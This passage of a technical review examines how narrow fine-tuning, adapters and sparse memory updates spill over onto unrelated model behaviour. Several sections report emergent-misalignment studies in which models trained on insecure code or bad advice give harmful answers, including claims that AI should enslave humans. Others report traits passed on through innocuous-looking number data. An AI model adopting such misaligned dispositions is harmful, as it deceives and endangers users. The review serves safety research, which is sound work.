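| (1, 1), the training input | $r$ | $r$ |
| (1, −1) | 0 | $r$ |
| (1, 0) | $r/2$ | $r$ |
| (0, 1) | $r/2$ | 0 |

With both weights free, the output for $(1,-1)$ stays the same because the two weight changes cancel. If $w_2$ is frozen, only $w_1$ changes, and that output changes by the full $r$. The output for $(0,1)$, which changed when both weights were free, now stays the same because it depends only on $w_2$.

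Freezing one weight also increases the total change on off-target inputs. If those inputs have independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared change in output equals the squared length of the weight movement, which is $r^2/2$ with both weights free and $r^2$ with one frozen. The gap grows with the number of weights. In a linear model with 100 weights and a training input of all ones, training every weight gives an average squared change of $r^2/100$, while training a single weight gives $r^2$.

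In a linear model, gradient descent on all the weights finds the smallest weight change that fits the training data, so a change confined to $P$ that also fits the data can't be smaller. Freezing weights therefore never reduces the average squared spillover onto off-target inputs that are spread evenly in all directions. It does reduce spillover if the off-target inputs depend mainly on the frozen weights. Real inputs aren't spread evenly, so a developer would have to know which weights the off-target inputs depend on to tell whether freezing would help.

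### The kernel of a bias and of an adapter

Editing a token's output bias changes that token's logit by the same amount on every input. The derivative of the logit with respect to the bias is always 1, so the kernel is 1 for every pair of inputs. A steering vector added just before the output matrix also changes each logit by the same amount on every input, since it acts as a set of output biases.

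A low-rank adapter is more selective. Let $u$ be the vector that enters a weight matrix on input $x$, and let $q$ be the derivative of the model's output with respect to the vector that leaves the matrix. Write $u'$ and $q'$ for the same quantities on input $x'$. Looking at one token position, training the whole matrix gives the kernel

$$(q\cdot q')\,(u\cdot u').$$

An adapter $BA$ starts with $B$ at zero, so at first only $B$ has a nonzero gradient, and the kernel is

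$$(q\cdot q')\,(Au\cdot Au').$$

The matrix $A$ starts with random entries, and a random matrix roughly preserves dot products, up to an overall scale that cancels in the formula for spillover. The adapter's kernel is therefore a noisy approximation of the full matrix's kernel, up to that scale. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues credit Malladi and coauthors (2023) with proving a bound on the difference between the two kernels.

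A low-rank adapter's kernel is a noisier approximation of the full-matrix kernel than a high-rank adapter's. If $u$ and $u'$ are perpendicular and of equal length, then $u\cdot u' = 0$, and training the full matrix on one input has no first-order effect on the other through this matrix. For a rank-$r$ adapter, the kernel between the two inputs typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt r$ times the kernel of an input with itself, or about 0.35 at rank 8. These errors partly average out across many layers. Early in training, an adapter should therefore affect roughly the same other inputs as full fine-tuning, with some extra random variation, even though the core is frozen. Later, the adapter's $A$ matrix changes too and the approximation gets worse.

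### A lower bound on spillover

The formula shows where spillover goes but not whether it can be avoided. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that in some conditions it can't. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the output over a chosen off-target distribution:

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\|f_{\hat\theta}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\,\big]$$

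where $\theta_0$ are the parameters before fine-tuning and $\hat\theta$ those after it.

The second definition uses the fine-tuning tangent space, the set of directions in which training can move the parameters. To first order, these are the linear combinations of the gradients at the training inputs. For a direction $v$ of length 1 in this space, the average squared change in the output on off-target inputs is $\mathbb{E}_x[(g(x)\cdot v)^2]$. The smallest value over all such directions is $\gamma^2$, and $\gamma$ is the tangent-space overlap. If $\gamma$ is above zero, every direction available to training changes off-target outputs.

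The theorem then states that

$$\text{Spill} \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the list of wanted changes, $c$ is a fixed constant, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest effect that a movement of length 1 can have on the training outputs. (The paper also has a factor for the scale of the outputs, set to 1 here.)

When the model is linear in its parameters, a parameter change of length 1 changes the training outputs by at most $\sigma_{\max}$, so fitting the output changes $r$ takes a parameter change of length at least $\|r\|/\sigma_{\max}$. Gradient descent keeps the parameter change inside the tangent space, where each unit of length changes off-target outputs by at least $\gamma$ on average. Multiplying the two gives the bound, an average off-target change of at least $\gamma\|r\|/\sigma_{\max}$.

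In nonlinear models, the gradients change as the parameters move, so the movement can leave the original tangent space, and the linear approximation also has an error. Awasthi and colleagues show that both effects grow with the square of $\|r\|$, while the main term grows in proportion to $\|r\|$. The main term therefore dominates when the wanted changes are small enough. Small parameter movement, which researchers usually use to prove that training converges, makes the spillover unavoidable here.

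The theorem holds for any differentiable core that meets its conditions on smoothness and training gradients. A developer could in principle compute $\gamma$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, which are properties of the particular core, but the proof doesn't give a usable value for $c$, so the result can't be turned into a number for a deployed model. The permitted size of $r$ also shrinks with the fourth power of $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest effect that a unit movement within the tangent space has on the training outputs. If two training inputs have nearly the same gradient, $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero and the theorem covers only very small edits.

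The bound also weakens as the training set grows, because $\gamma$ is set by the weakest direction and additional inputs add directions. Spillover can occur even when $\gamma = 0$. Suppose a two-weight linear model trains on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and all off-target inputs are multiples of $(1,0)$. The direction $(0,1)$ has no off-target effect, so $\gamma = 0$, yet an edit that changes the output at $(1,0)$ also changes the output at every nonzero off-target input.

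### Synthetic experiments

Awasthi and colleagues tested the account on small models, mainly a linear model and a single attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors from one of two populations, A and B. They pretrained each model on 5,000 examples from both populations, then shifted the labels of a few examples from A and fine-tuned on those for 50 steps. They measured spillover as the mean squared change in output on 1,000 new examples from B, and averaged each condition over 40 random trials.

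In the first experiment, each population lay close to its own six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared between none and all of their six directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the spillover grew with the overlap:

| Model | No shared directions | All directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

The increase is about 60-fold for the linear model and 24-fold for the attention model. The recipe for the new labels implies a mean squared shift of roughly 0.16 on A, so at full overlap the outputs on B moved about as much as the developers intended the outputs on A to move.

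When A and B share all six directions, they have the same distribution, and nothing in an input shows which population it came from. A model that learned the new rule for A correctly would have to apply it to B. The large change in B is therefore ordinary generalization, and it counts as spillover only because the experimenters classified B as off-target. The intermediate overlaps are closer to what a developer would worry about, and spillover increased steadily across them.

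The second experiment tested whether spillover depends simply on distance, with inputs near the training examples changing most. Awasthi and colleagues gave both populations the same mean but multiplied the variance of B by factors of up to 80, which moved its points further from A. The spillover grew with distance, which refutes the idea that faraway inputs are unaffected. But the design favors that result, because the distant inputs are also larger. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles the change in its output, so quadrupling the variance quadruples the mean squared change for the same weight update.

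The subspace experiment is better evidence against distance as the explanation for spillover. All the inputs have mean zero, so the average squared distance between a point from A and an independent point from B is the same however many directions the subspaces share. Spillover in the linear model still varied 60-fold as the number of shared directions changed.

In a related test, *GradientSpace* (2025) took 500 pairs of sentences and compared the similarity of their input embeddings with the similarity of the gradients they produced in adapters on Llama 2-7B. Embedding similarity was a poor predictor of gradient similarity. An adapter can get different updates from similar texts, or similar updates from different texts.

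In the third experiment, Awasthi and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. With 100 fine-tuning examples, the penalty substantially reduced the movement of the attention model's weights, but spillover at high overlap remained large. The two-weight model suggests why. With one training input, a penalty of strength $\sigma$ multiplies the change at every input by $k/(k+\sigma)$, where $k$ is the kernel of the training input with itself. With $k = 2$ and $\sigma = 2$, the change at $(1,1)$ falls from $r$ to $r/2$ and the change at $(0,1)$ from $r/2$ to $r/4$, so the edit is weaker but no more local. With several training inputs, the factors differ by direction, so the changes don't always shrink in proportion.

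*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a similar pattern for fine-tuning on narrow tasks. Many stabilizing methods mainly changed how fast the model moved along a shared curve relating task loss to broad ability, rather than the curve itself. Models equally far from their starting weights could generalize very differently.

### Whether the theorem covers frozen cores

Awasthi and colleagues trained all the weights of their models, so extending their theorem to frozen cores is an inference from its form. The theorem applies to any differentiable function of the trained parameters. A model with a frozen core and a small trainable part is such a function, with the frozen weights as constants, so replacing every gradient with the gradient over $P$ gives a bound for it.

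In the two-weight example, with off-target inputs spread evenly as before, freezing $w_2$ leaves $\gamma = 1$ but lowers $\sigma_{\max}^2$ from 2 to 1. The bound and the actual spillover both double. In general, freezing weights can't raise $\sigma_{\max}$, so it can't reduce the smallest weight change that fits the data. The effect of freezing on $\gamma$ depends on which weights stay free.

The theorem's conditions are harder to meet with very small trainable parts, because the trainable part must be able to adjust every output on every training input independently. A language model has one logit for each token, so a 32,000-token vocabulary requires at least 32,000 trainable parameters for one training position. The five-vector soft prompt for T5 has 20,480, so the theorem in this form doesn't cover it. A developer could instead apply the theorem to a single quantity, such as the difference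 between the logits of two answers, but the bound would then apply only to that quantity.

Other gaps also apply to full fine-tuning. The theorem assumes squared error, while language models train on the log-probability of tokens, so training keeps pushing the logits apart and never reaches an exact fit. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. This can greatly change the effect on other inputs. Suppose the two-weight model trains on $(1, 0.1)$. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ ten times as far as $w_2$, and the output at $(0,1)$ changes by about $0.1r$. Adam moves both weights by nearly the same amount, and the output at $(0,1)$ changes by about $0.9r$. Awasthi and colleagues expect that their argument could be adapted to other optimizers.

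The theorem also covers only one round of fine-tuning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a limit on the number of edits a model can take before the expected disturbance to other behavior exceeds a set tolerance. The limit grows with the square root of the model's width, so a model four times as wide could take twice as many edits. This result depends on the assumption that the model's features lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The paper describes the limit as a hard ceiling in one passage but acknowledges in another that individual sequences of edits can exceed it harmlessly or fail before reaching it.

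### Do gradients predict spillover in language models?

For a language model, the one-step formula has to produce changes in probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes it as a product of three factors. After a step of size $\eta$ on a training pair $(x,y)$, the log-probabilities at another input $x'$ change by about

$$-\eta\; A(x')\; K(x',x)\; G(x,y).$$

The last factor $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $x$, so it is large when the model was far from the wanted answer. $K$ is the tangent kernel, which now has an entry for every pair of vocabulary tokens. $A$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, because each later token depends on the ones before it.

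The formula describes a single step. It can predict the result of a whole training run from the starting model only if $K$ stays roughly constant. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found support for a weaker condition in fine-tuned language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. Their paper, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, uses this kind of influence to suggest why fine-tuning strengthens some types of hallucination. A later thesis on the same framework, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), cautions that extending it to language models is not straightforward.

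Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the linear approximation by training rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, and comparing its predictions with those of its linearized copy. With no penalty on movement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 0.21 on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 0.54 on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. If these are averages per input, 0.54 is a large gap for a two-way choice, about what results when one model gives an answer 99% and the other gives it 55%. A strong penalty cut the divergence to 0.11 and 0.32, but accuracy on the grammar task dropped from 79.7% to 74.6%. Weak penalties slightly increased the divergence on the sentiment task. The linear account is therefore only a rough guide, even for a small model.

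The most direct test on larger models involves emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, asked whether the gradients of the code examples point toward those harmful answers. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and scored each by the similarity between its gradient and the gradients of harmful answers. The table gives the chance that a random insecure example outscores a random secure one, where 0.5 means no signal:

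| Model | Gradients before insecure-code training | Gradients after it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

If a fixed starting kernel explained the misalignment, the signal should already be present in the first column. It was weak in Qwen and slightly reversed in Mistral, so the connection between insecure code and harmful answers seems to form during training, a change the linear account leaves out. Reddy and colleagues compressed the gradients and used only the last four transformer blocks, so the test could have missed an early signal. Still, the result is evidence against using the starting kernel to predict this kind of side effect.

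The same method worked better on a more common problem, which is that ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals even when none of it looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues took a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, that had no misalignment training, and used it to score 939,343 instruction examples by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe responses. They removed the top 20% and fine-tuned three other models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on the rest. When the models were trained on all the data, an automated attack succeeded 47.7% of the time against Qwen, 38% against Llama and 48% against Olmo. Gradient filtering lowered these rates to 37%, 30% and 41%. Removing the same share of examples with a language model that judged their content gave 47.3%, 39% and 46%. So gradients from a model that had not gone through the training carried information about its side effects, and this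 information transferred to other models. Unlike the insecure-code test, which only found a correlation, this experiment changed the training data and measured the effect.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures something close to tangent-space overlap. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction in parameter space, to find the directions that matter most for safe behavior, then computes how much of a fine-tuning update lies along them. Over seven datasets and with all weights trained, this score separated the datasets that damaged safety more from those that damaged it less, although every dataset made the model more harmful. A developer can compute the score from the training data and the matrix, without examples of the eventual failures.

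Inputs on the same topic, as a developer would define it, may not have similar gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared gradients across benchmark datasets and found that datasets with the same answer format, such as a single letter, had well-aligned gradients whatever the task, while those with different formats had almost perpendicular gradients. The pattern held across model sizes and families and throughout training. An update trained on multiple-choice medical questions may therefore affect multiple-choice law questions more than medical questions that call for an essay. If so, a locality test organized by subject would check the wrong inputs.

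### Other explanations of broad effects from narrow data

Awasthi and colleagues offer tangent-space overlap only as a plausible explanation for emergent misalignment. One popular competing account is that the narrow data activates a general character the model already contains. Reddy and colleagues describe work in which Wang and coauthors found "misaligned persona" features inside models, whose activity predicts and controls the effect, and Soligo and coauthors found that different harmful datasets push models toward a shared internal direction. Soligo and coauthors argue that behaving badly in general is a more stable solution, with lower loss, than behaving badly on one task only.

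These accounts are compatible with the kernel account. If many harmful answers depend on one internal feature, their gradients will overlap, and training on one will make the others more likely. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect varies with the training data, whereas a shared direction implies that it should look much the same. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions they extracted after training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but for medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Rewriting the content as code instead of advice roughly halved the effect on average, which fits the finding that gradients depend on format.

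Li and colleagues propose that distance in the original model's internal activations determines which prompts get a different answer after training. They ran 822 chat prompts through each model before training and measured how far each prompt lay from the center of the training data. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The untrained models showed almost no relation (−0.07). The −0.73 probably overstates the relation, because they chose the layer with the best correlation and reported average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out variation between individual prompts. In three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, and an open-ended prompt may simply leave more room for a harmful answer.

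Li and colleagues measured distance between the activations that the model computes from its inputs, while Awasthi and colleagues, who found that distance doesn't predict spillover, measured it between the raw inputs. This difference may explain why their findings seem to conflict. In the kernel for a weight matrix, $(q\cdot q')(u\cdot u')$, the second factor is the similarity of the activations that enter the matrix. Activation distance is thus one component of the kernel, and it may predict spillover well without being the whole mechanism. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds support from another set of runs, in which activations on the test prompts before training predicted detailed differences in alignment scores afterward, and training shifted the activations for training and test prompts in overlapping directions.

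Another explanation places the cause in pretraining. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that next-token training on documents can link two behaviors so that the second stays mostly hidden until later fine-tuning targets the first. The kernel account does not explain why two inputs share gradient directions, and such a link would be one reason. It would also mean that freezing a core preserves its couplings, which a later small update could expose.

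Some of what these theories try to explain may be an artifact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with adapters but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that recovery came from a difference in response length between the two datasets. With the lengths matched, the model could be repeatedly misaligned and realigned.

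## Measured side effects of updates that leave the core frozen

The spillover theorem implies that some small updates must change off-target outputs, but only experiments can show how large those changes are in a deployed model. The most useful experiments teach a model the same material in several ways and then test it on something else.

### The same facts taught in three ways

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts in sequence from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answer. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% after LoRA, and by 11% after their own method, sparse memory finetuning.

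The method requires a model with a memory layer. In one of the model's 22 layers, a table with a million slots replaces the feed-forward part. Each slot holds a key and a value vector. For every token, the layer makes four queries, finds the 32 slots whose keys best match each query, and returns a weighted average of their values. Fine-tuning changes only the values in 500 slots at each step and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

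The tangent kernel shows why this should limit spillover. Suppose inputs $x$ and $x'$ read the sets of slots $I$ and $I'$, with weights $p_i$ and $p'_i$, and let $q$ and $q'$ be the derivatives of the model's output with respect to the retrieved vector. For one query at one token position, the kernel over the values is

$$(q\cdot q')\sum_{i\,\in\, I\cap I'} p_i\,p'_i.$$

If the two inputs share no slots, the kernel is exactly zero. An input that reads none of the edited slots gets exactly the same output as before, however large the edits are, because everything else it passes through is frozen. LoRA doesn't have this property because it runs on every input.

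Real inputs do share slots, because some slots help with grammar or other general features of text. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new facts used, the model still forgot a lot. They therefore rank the slots by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1},$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the current batch reads slot $i$, and $b(i)$ is how many of $|B| = 1{,}000$ background batches of ordinary web text read it. The second factor is about 6.9 for a slot that no background batch reads, 4.5 for one that ten batches read, and zero for one that every batch reads. Ranking by $c(i)$ alone gave similar learning but more forgetting. Forgetting also increased when the background was TriviaQA itself, since the ranking then ignored slots that other subjects use. How local the update turns out to be thus depends on whether the background text resembles the off-target inputs.

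All three headline percentages describe models that could answer few of the test questions to begin with. Baselines trained so gently that they barely changed scored only 0.14 on NaturalQuestions. If that was the starting score, full fine-tuning reduced it to about 0.015 and LoRA to about 0.04. The sparse method started somewhat higher because its memory layer made it a different pretrained model.

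The methods also used different optimizers: AdamW for the two baselines and plain gradient descent (SGD) for sparse memory. Lin and colleagues give some results for the baselines with SGD:

| Baseline trained with SGD | F1 on the new facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions | Loss on GSM8K math (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
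| Full fine-tuning, moderate learning rate | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, high learning rate | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |

LoRA lost about 36% on NaturalQuestions with SGD, compared with 71% with AdamW, but it learned less than the 0.7 or more that the baselines reached with AdamW and that sparse memory reached with SGD. Lin and colleagues say that sparse memory still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. The order of the three methods therefore looks sound, but the size of the gaps depends on the training setup. The second and third rows show that the order can also depend on the test. LoRA and full fine-tuning learned about the same amount, but LoRA lost less on factual questions and slightly more on math.

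### A second comparison on medical questions

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, repeated the comparison on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a smaller model without a memory layer. They added one beside the feed-forward part in each of three layers and trained the model on multiple-choice medical exam questions. They measured side effects with TriviaQA and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

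| Update | Medical exam accuracy | Perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory with a trained scale | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

LoRA lowered the TriviaQA score by about two thirds as much as full fine-tuning, even though it trained only 9 million parameters instead of 494 million. The plain sparse method had almost no measurable side effects, but it learned only about half as much as LoRA. The variant in the third row learned more because it could also adjust how strongly the memory layer contributes, and it lost 3.3 points on TriviaQA. So part of the sparse method's advantage comes from learning less, though this variant still lost less per point gained than LoRA.

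The sparse method had smaller side effects than LoRA even though it could change nearly five times as many parameters over the whole run, about 44 million. It changed at most 1.4 million in any one step. Gupta, Shah and colleagues suggest that its side effects were smaller because each memory slot affects only the inputs for which the model reads it, while LoRA adapters affect every input. They caution that they haven't separated this from the effect of an earlier stage, in which they trained the new memory layers on 50,000 chat responses.

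*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found little forgetting with sparse updates and severe losses on GSM8K with full fine-tuning.

### Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

Both comparisons agree with the usual finding, which Biderman and coauthors stated in the title of their 2024 paper, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less". In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They trained RoBERTa-base on six text classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same accuracy, and measured forgetting as the loss on a sample of the model's pretraining data. LoRA still forgot less on every task.

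This advantage reversed at high learning rates, where LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Forgetting also depended on the constant $\alpha$, which sets the adapter's strength in the adapted layer's weights, $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Setting $\alpha = 8$ at every rank gave the same accuracy on the trained task as the more common $\alpha = 2r$ but caused far more forgetting. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does during instruction tuning, but is more sensitive to the learning rate. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites a finding that LoRA often, but not always, forgets less than full fine-tuning.

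Shuttleworth and colleagues trace LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", which are strong new singular vectors in a weight matrix that point in a different direction from all the original ones. LoRA tends to add these, while full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the existing vectors. In the RoBERTa models, the number of intruder dimensions had a 0.97 correlation with forgetting and no significant relation to test accuracy.

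To test whether the intruders cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix, with singular value $\sigma$ and directions $u$ and $v$, and rescaled it:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,u\,\sigma\, v^\top$$

The factor $\lambda$ scales the intruder, so $\lambda = 1$ leaves it unchanged and $\lambda = 0$ removes it. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on math, $\lambda = 0.3$ reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit didn't come from shrinking the matrix. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the spillover and that little of that spillover is necessary for the trained task. However, two thirds of the forgetting remained in this example, and the experiment scaled only one intruder per matrix.

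The comparison reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each one. Models trained with LoRA at any rank lost earlier abilities faster than fully fine-tuned models did, and those with the lowest ranks lost them fastest. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. For a developer who plans many small merged updates, this is probably the most worrying result here, because the updates that were most local in parameters did the most cumulative damage.

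*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite on its sequence of tasks, with less forgetting under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning ended with a higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%), because it learned each task so much better that it stayed ahead despite forgetting more. In a separate test with three random seeds, cutting the adapter from 296,000 trained parameters to 51,000 did not reduce forgetting, which was 2.6% with the larger adapter and 2.9% with the smaller.

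In a six-task sequence from the same paper, forgetting stayed near zero for several tasks, then jumped when the model trained on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. Most of the forgetting was on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both tasks use sentence pairs, so this might be another case in which inputs of the same format have overlapping gradients, though the paper doesn't test that.

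*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It analyzes a "student" network that learns to copy one "teacher" network and then another. LoRA protects what the student learned from the first teacher only if training on the second begins before the student's units have specialized in the first task. Once they have specialized, LoRA reuses those units and causes as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. A heavily trained language model might resemble the second case for its strongest skills, but a toy network can't show whether it does.

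### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

Besides causing forgetting, an update can add a behavior where nobody wanted it, which benchmarks of old skills may not detect. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers with security flaws, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as advice to harm people or claims that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and near zero for weaker models. These rates come from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, with GPT-4o as the judge, so they aren't estimates of how often a user would see such an answer.

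Three controls showed what did not cause the effect:

- Training on matching examples of secure code did not make the model broadly misaligned.
- Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. That model complied more often but didn't volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions.
- Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's message had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes.

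The last control is the most informative because it kept the training answers the same and changed only the request. Betley and colleagues think the model generalizes from the intent the answers seem to reveal. Whatever the mechanism, we can't predict how broadly the model's behavior will change from the training answers alone.

The article's main text doesn't specify which weights these runs changed, so its rates don't show what a frozen core would have prevented. The evidence on small trainable parts comes from Turner and coauthors (2025). According to Betley and colleagues, they trained models on narrow sets of bad medical, financial and sports advice and got misalignment rates of up to 40%. The effect appeared in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and persisted when the trainable part was a single rank-1 adapter. Betley and colleagues don't give the rate for that adapter, so the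 40% may not apply to it. But the result does show that a broad change in character doesn't require a broad change in weights.

Training data that looks harmless can also have side effects. In a 2025 experiment by Betley and coauthors, training on archaic bird names could bring out a nineteenth-century persona. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model became misaligned after training on number sequences that a misaligned model had generated. The experimenters had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, so reading the data would not have revealed the problem. A developer therefore can't rely on the apparent topic of the training data to decide which inputs to test.

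The form of the question affects how much of this spillover a test detects. Betley and colleagues trained another set of models on number sequences with sinister associations, and these gave the most misaligned answers when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. Asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template also raised the misalignment rate, even in models that had seemed unaffected when asked in plain language.

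Stopping training early to avoid misalignment seems to require giving up some of the intended training. Betley and colleagues evaluated Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps. Their coding behavior had already diverged by then and kept improving afterward.

### Traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects without needing to know which questions would elicit misaligned answers. They ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and the seven original models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between each fine-tuned model's middle-layer activations and those of its original.

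This average difference reflected the training topic even though the web text had nothing to do with the training, which should not have happened if the updates were behaviorally local. When Minder and colleagues translated the difference into vocabulary tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model. They also added an amplified copy of the difference to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking started to write about methods for baking cakes.

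An automated investigator built on GPT-5 tested this reading of the traces by trying to work out what each model had been trained to do. It identified the general topic for 91% of the models when given the traces and five exchanges, and for 39% when given 50 exchanges and no traces. Most of the side effect was therefore hard to find just by talking to the model.

A trace in the activations needn't affect outputs, and the amplified copy exaggerates whatever effect it has. A further test addresses this. Minder and colleagues replaced the model's activations along the trace direction with those of the original model and measured the change in loss. Loss on the fine-tuning data went up in all three models they tried, so the trace was helping the model fit that data. Loss on unrelated text went down in the Qwen and Llama models, which means that the trace had been making their ordinary predictions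 slightly worse. (The Gemma model's activations had moved so much that swapping in the original ones along other directions was also disruptive, so its result on unrelated text is hard to interpret.)

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. The training examples all share a topic, so a constant push toward that topic lowers the loss on every one, and the data has no other text on which the push would raise it. This resembles an output bias or a steering vector, which also shifts every input in the same way. The similarity score used to compare prefixes and adapters on emotion labeling is unaffected by such a shift, so the adapter's near-perfect 0.998 doesn't rule out this kind of trace.

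The main text doesn't report results separately for adapters and full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it whether freezing the core weakens the traces. The explanation doesn't depend on whether the core is frozen, since an adapter or a single added vector can produce a constant push as easily as a change to all the weights.

### Whether adapters work in their own subspace

An adapter could in principle write to directions in the activations that the frozen core doesn't use, which would make its effects much easier to separate from the core's own computation. Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, tested this idea on a 24-layer model that they had trained on English. They froze its layers and trained adapters, small two-layer networks placed after each feed-forward part, to teach it German, French, Hebrew or Arabic. The main findings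 also held for LoRA. They also trained the input and output embeddings, because an English-only model needs this to learn a new language, so the core was not completely frozen.

Alabi and colleagues tested whether the adapters worked in an isolated subspace. They identified the activation coordinates that best distinguished adapted from unadapted vectors, then set those coordinates of the adapter's output to zero. If the adapters had their own subspace, this should hurt the new language, while zeroing other coordinates should do little. Zeroing the identified coordinates raised perplexity sharply, but zeroing random coordinates, or the ones that seemed least important, also raised it substantially. They therefore rejected the hypothesis.

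This test has two weaknesses. An isolated subspace can lie at an angle to the coordinate axes, in which case it involves nearly every coordinate and zeroing any of them would hurt performance. The test also measured performance in the new language, whereas checking whether the adapters interfere with the core's original abilities would require measuring the adapted model's English.

The same paper has more persuasive evidence. Alabi and colleagues took English words labeled by part of speech and found the two directions along which the model's activations for them varied most. They then projected the German and French activations of the adapted models onto these directions. The parts of speech formed groups in nearly the same arrangement in all three languages. The corresponding directions in the adapted models had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the English ones at almost every layer,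 far higher than unrelated directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would have. The adapters seem to reuse the core's representation of grammar.

Decoding the intermediate layers into words supported the same conclusion. When the adapted model processed German or Arabic, its middle layers still decoded mostly to English words, and the new language became dominant only in the last two layers. Removing the adapter from a single earlier layer usually did little harm, but removing it from either of the last two raised perplexity by more than 100.

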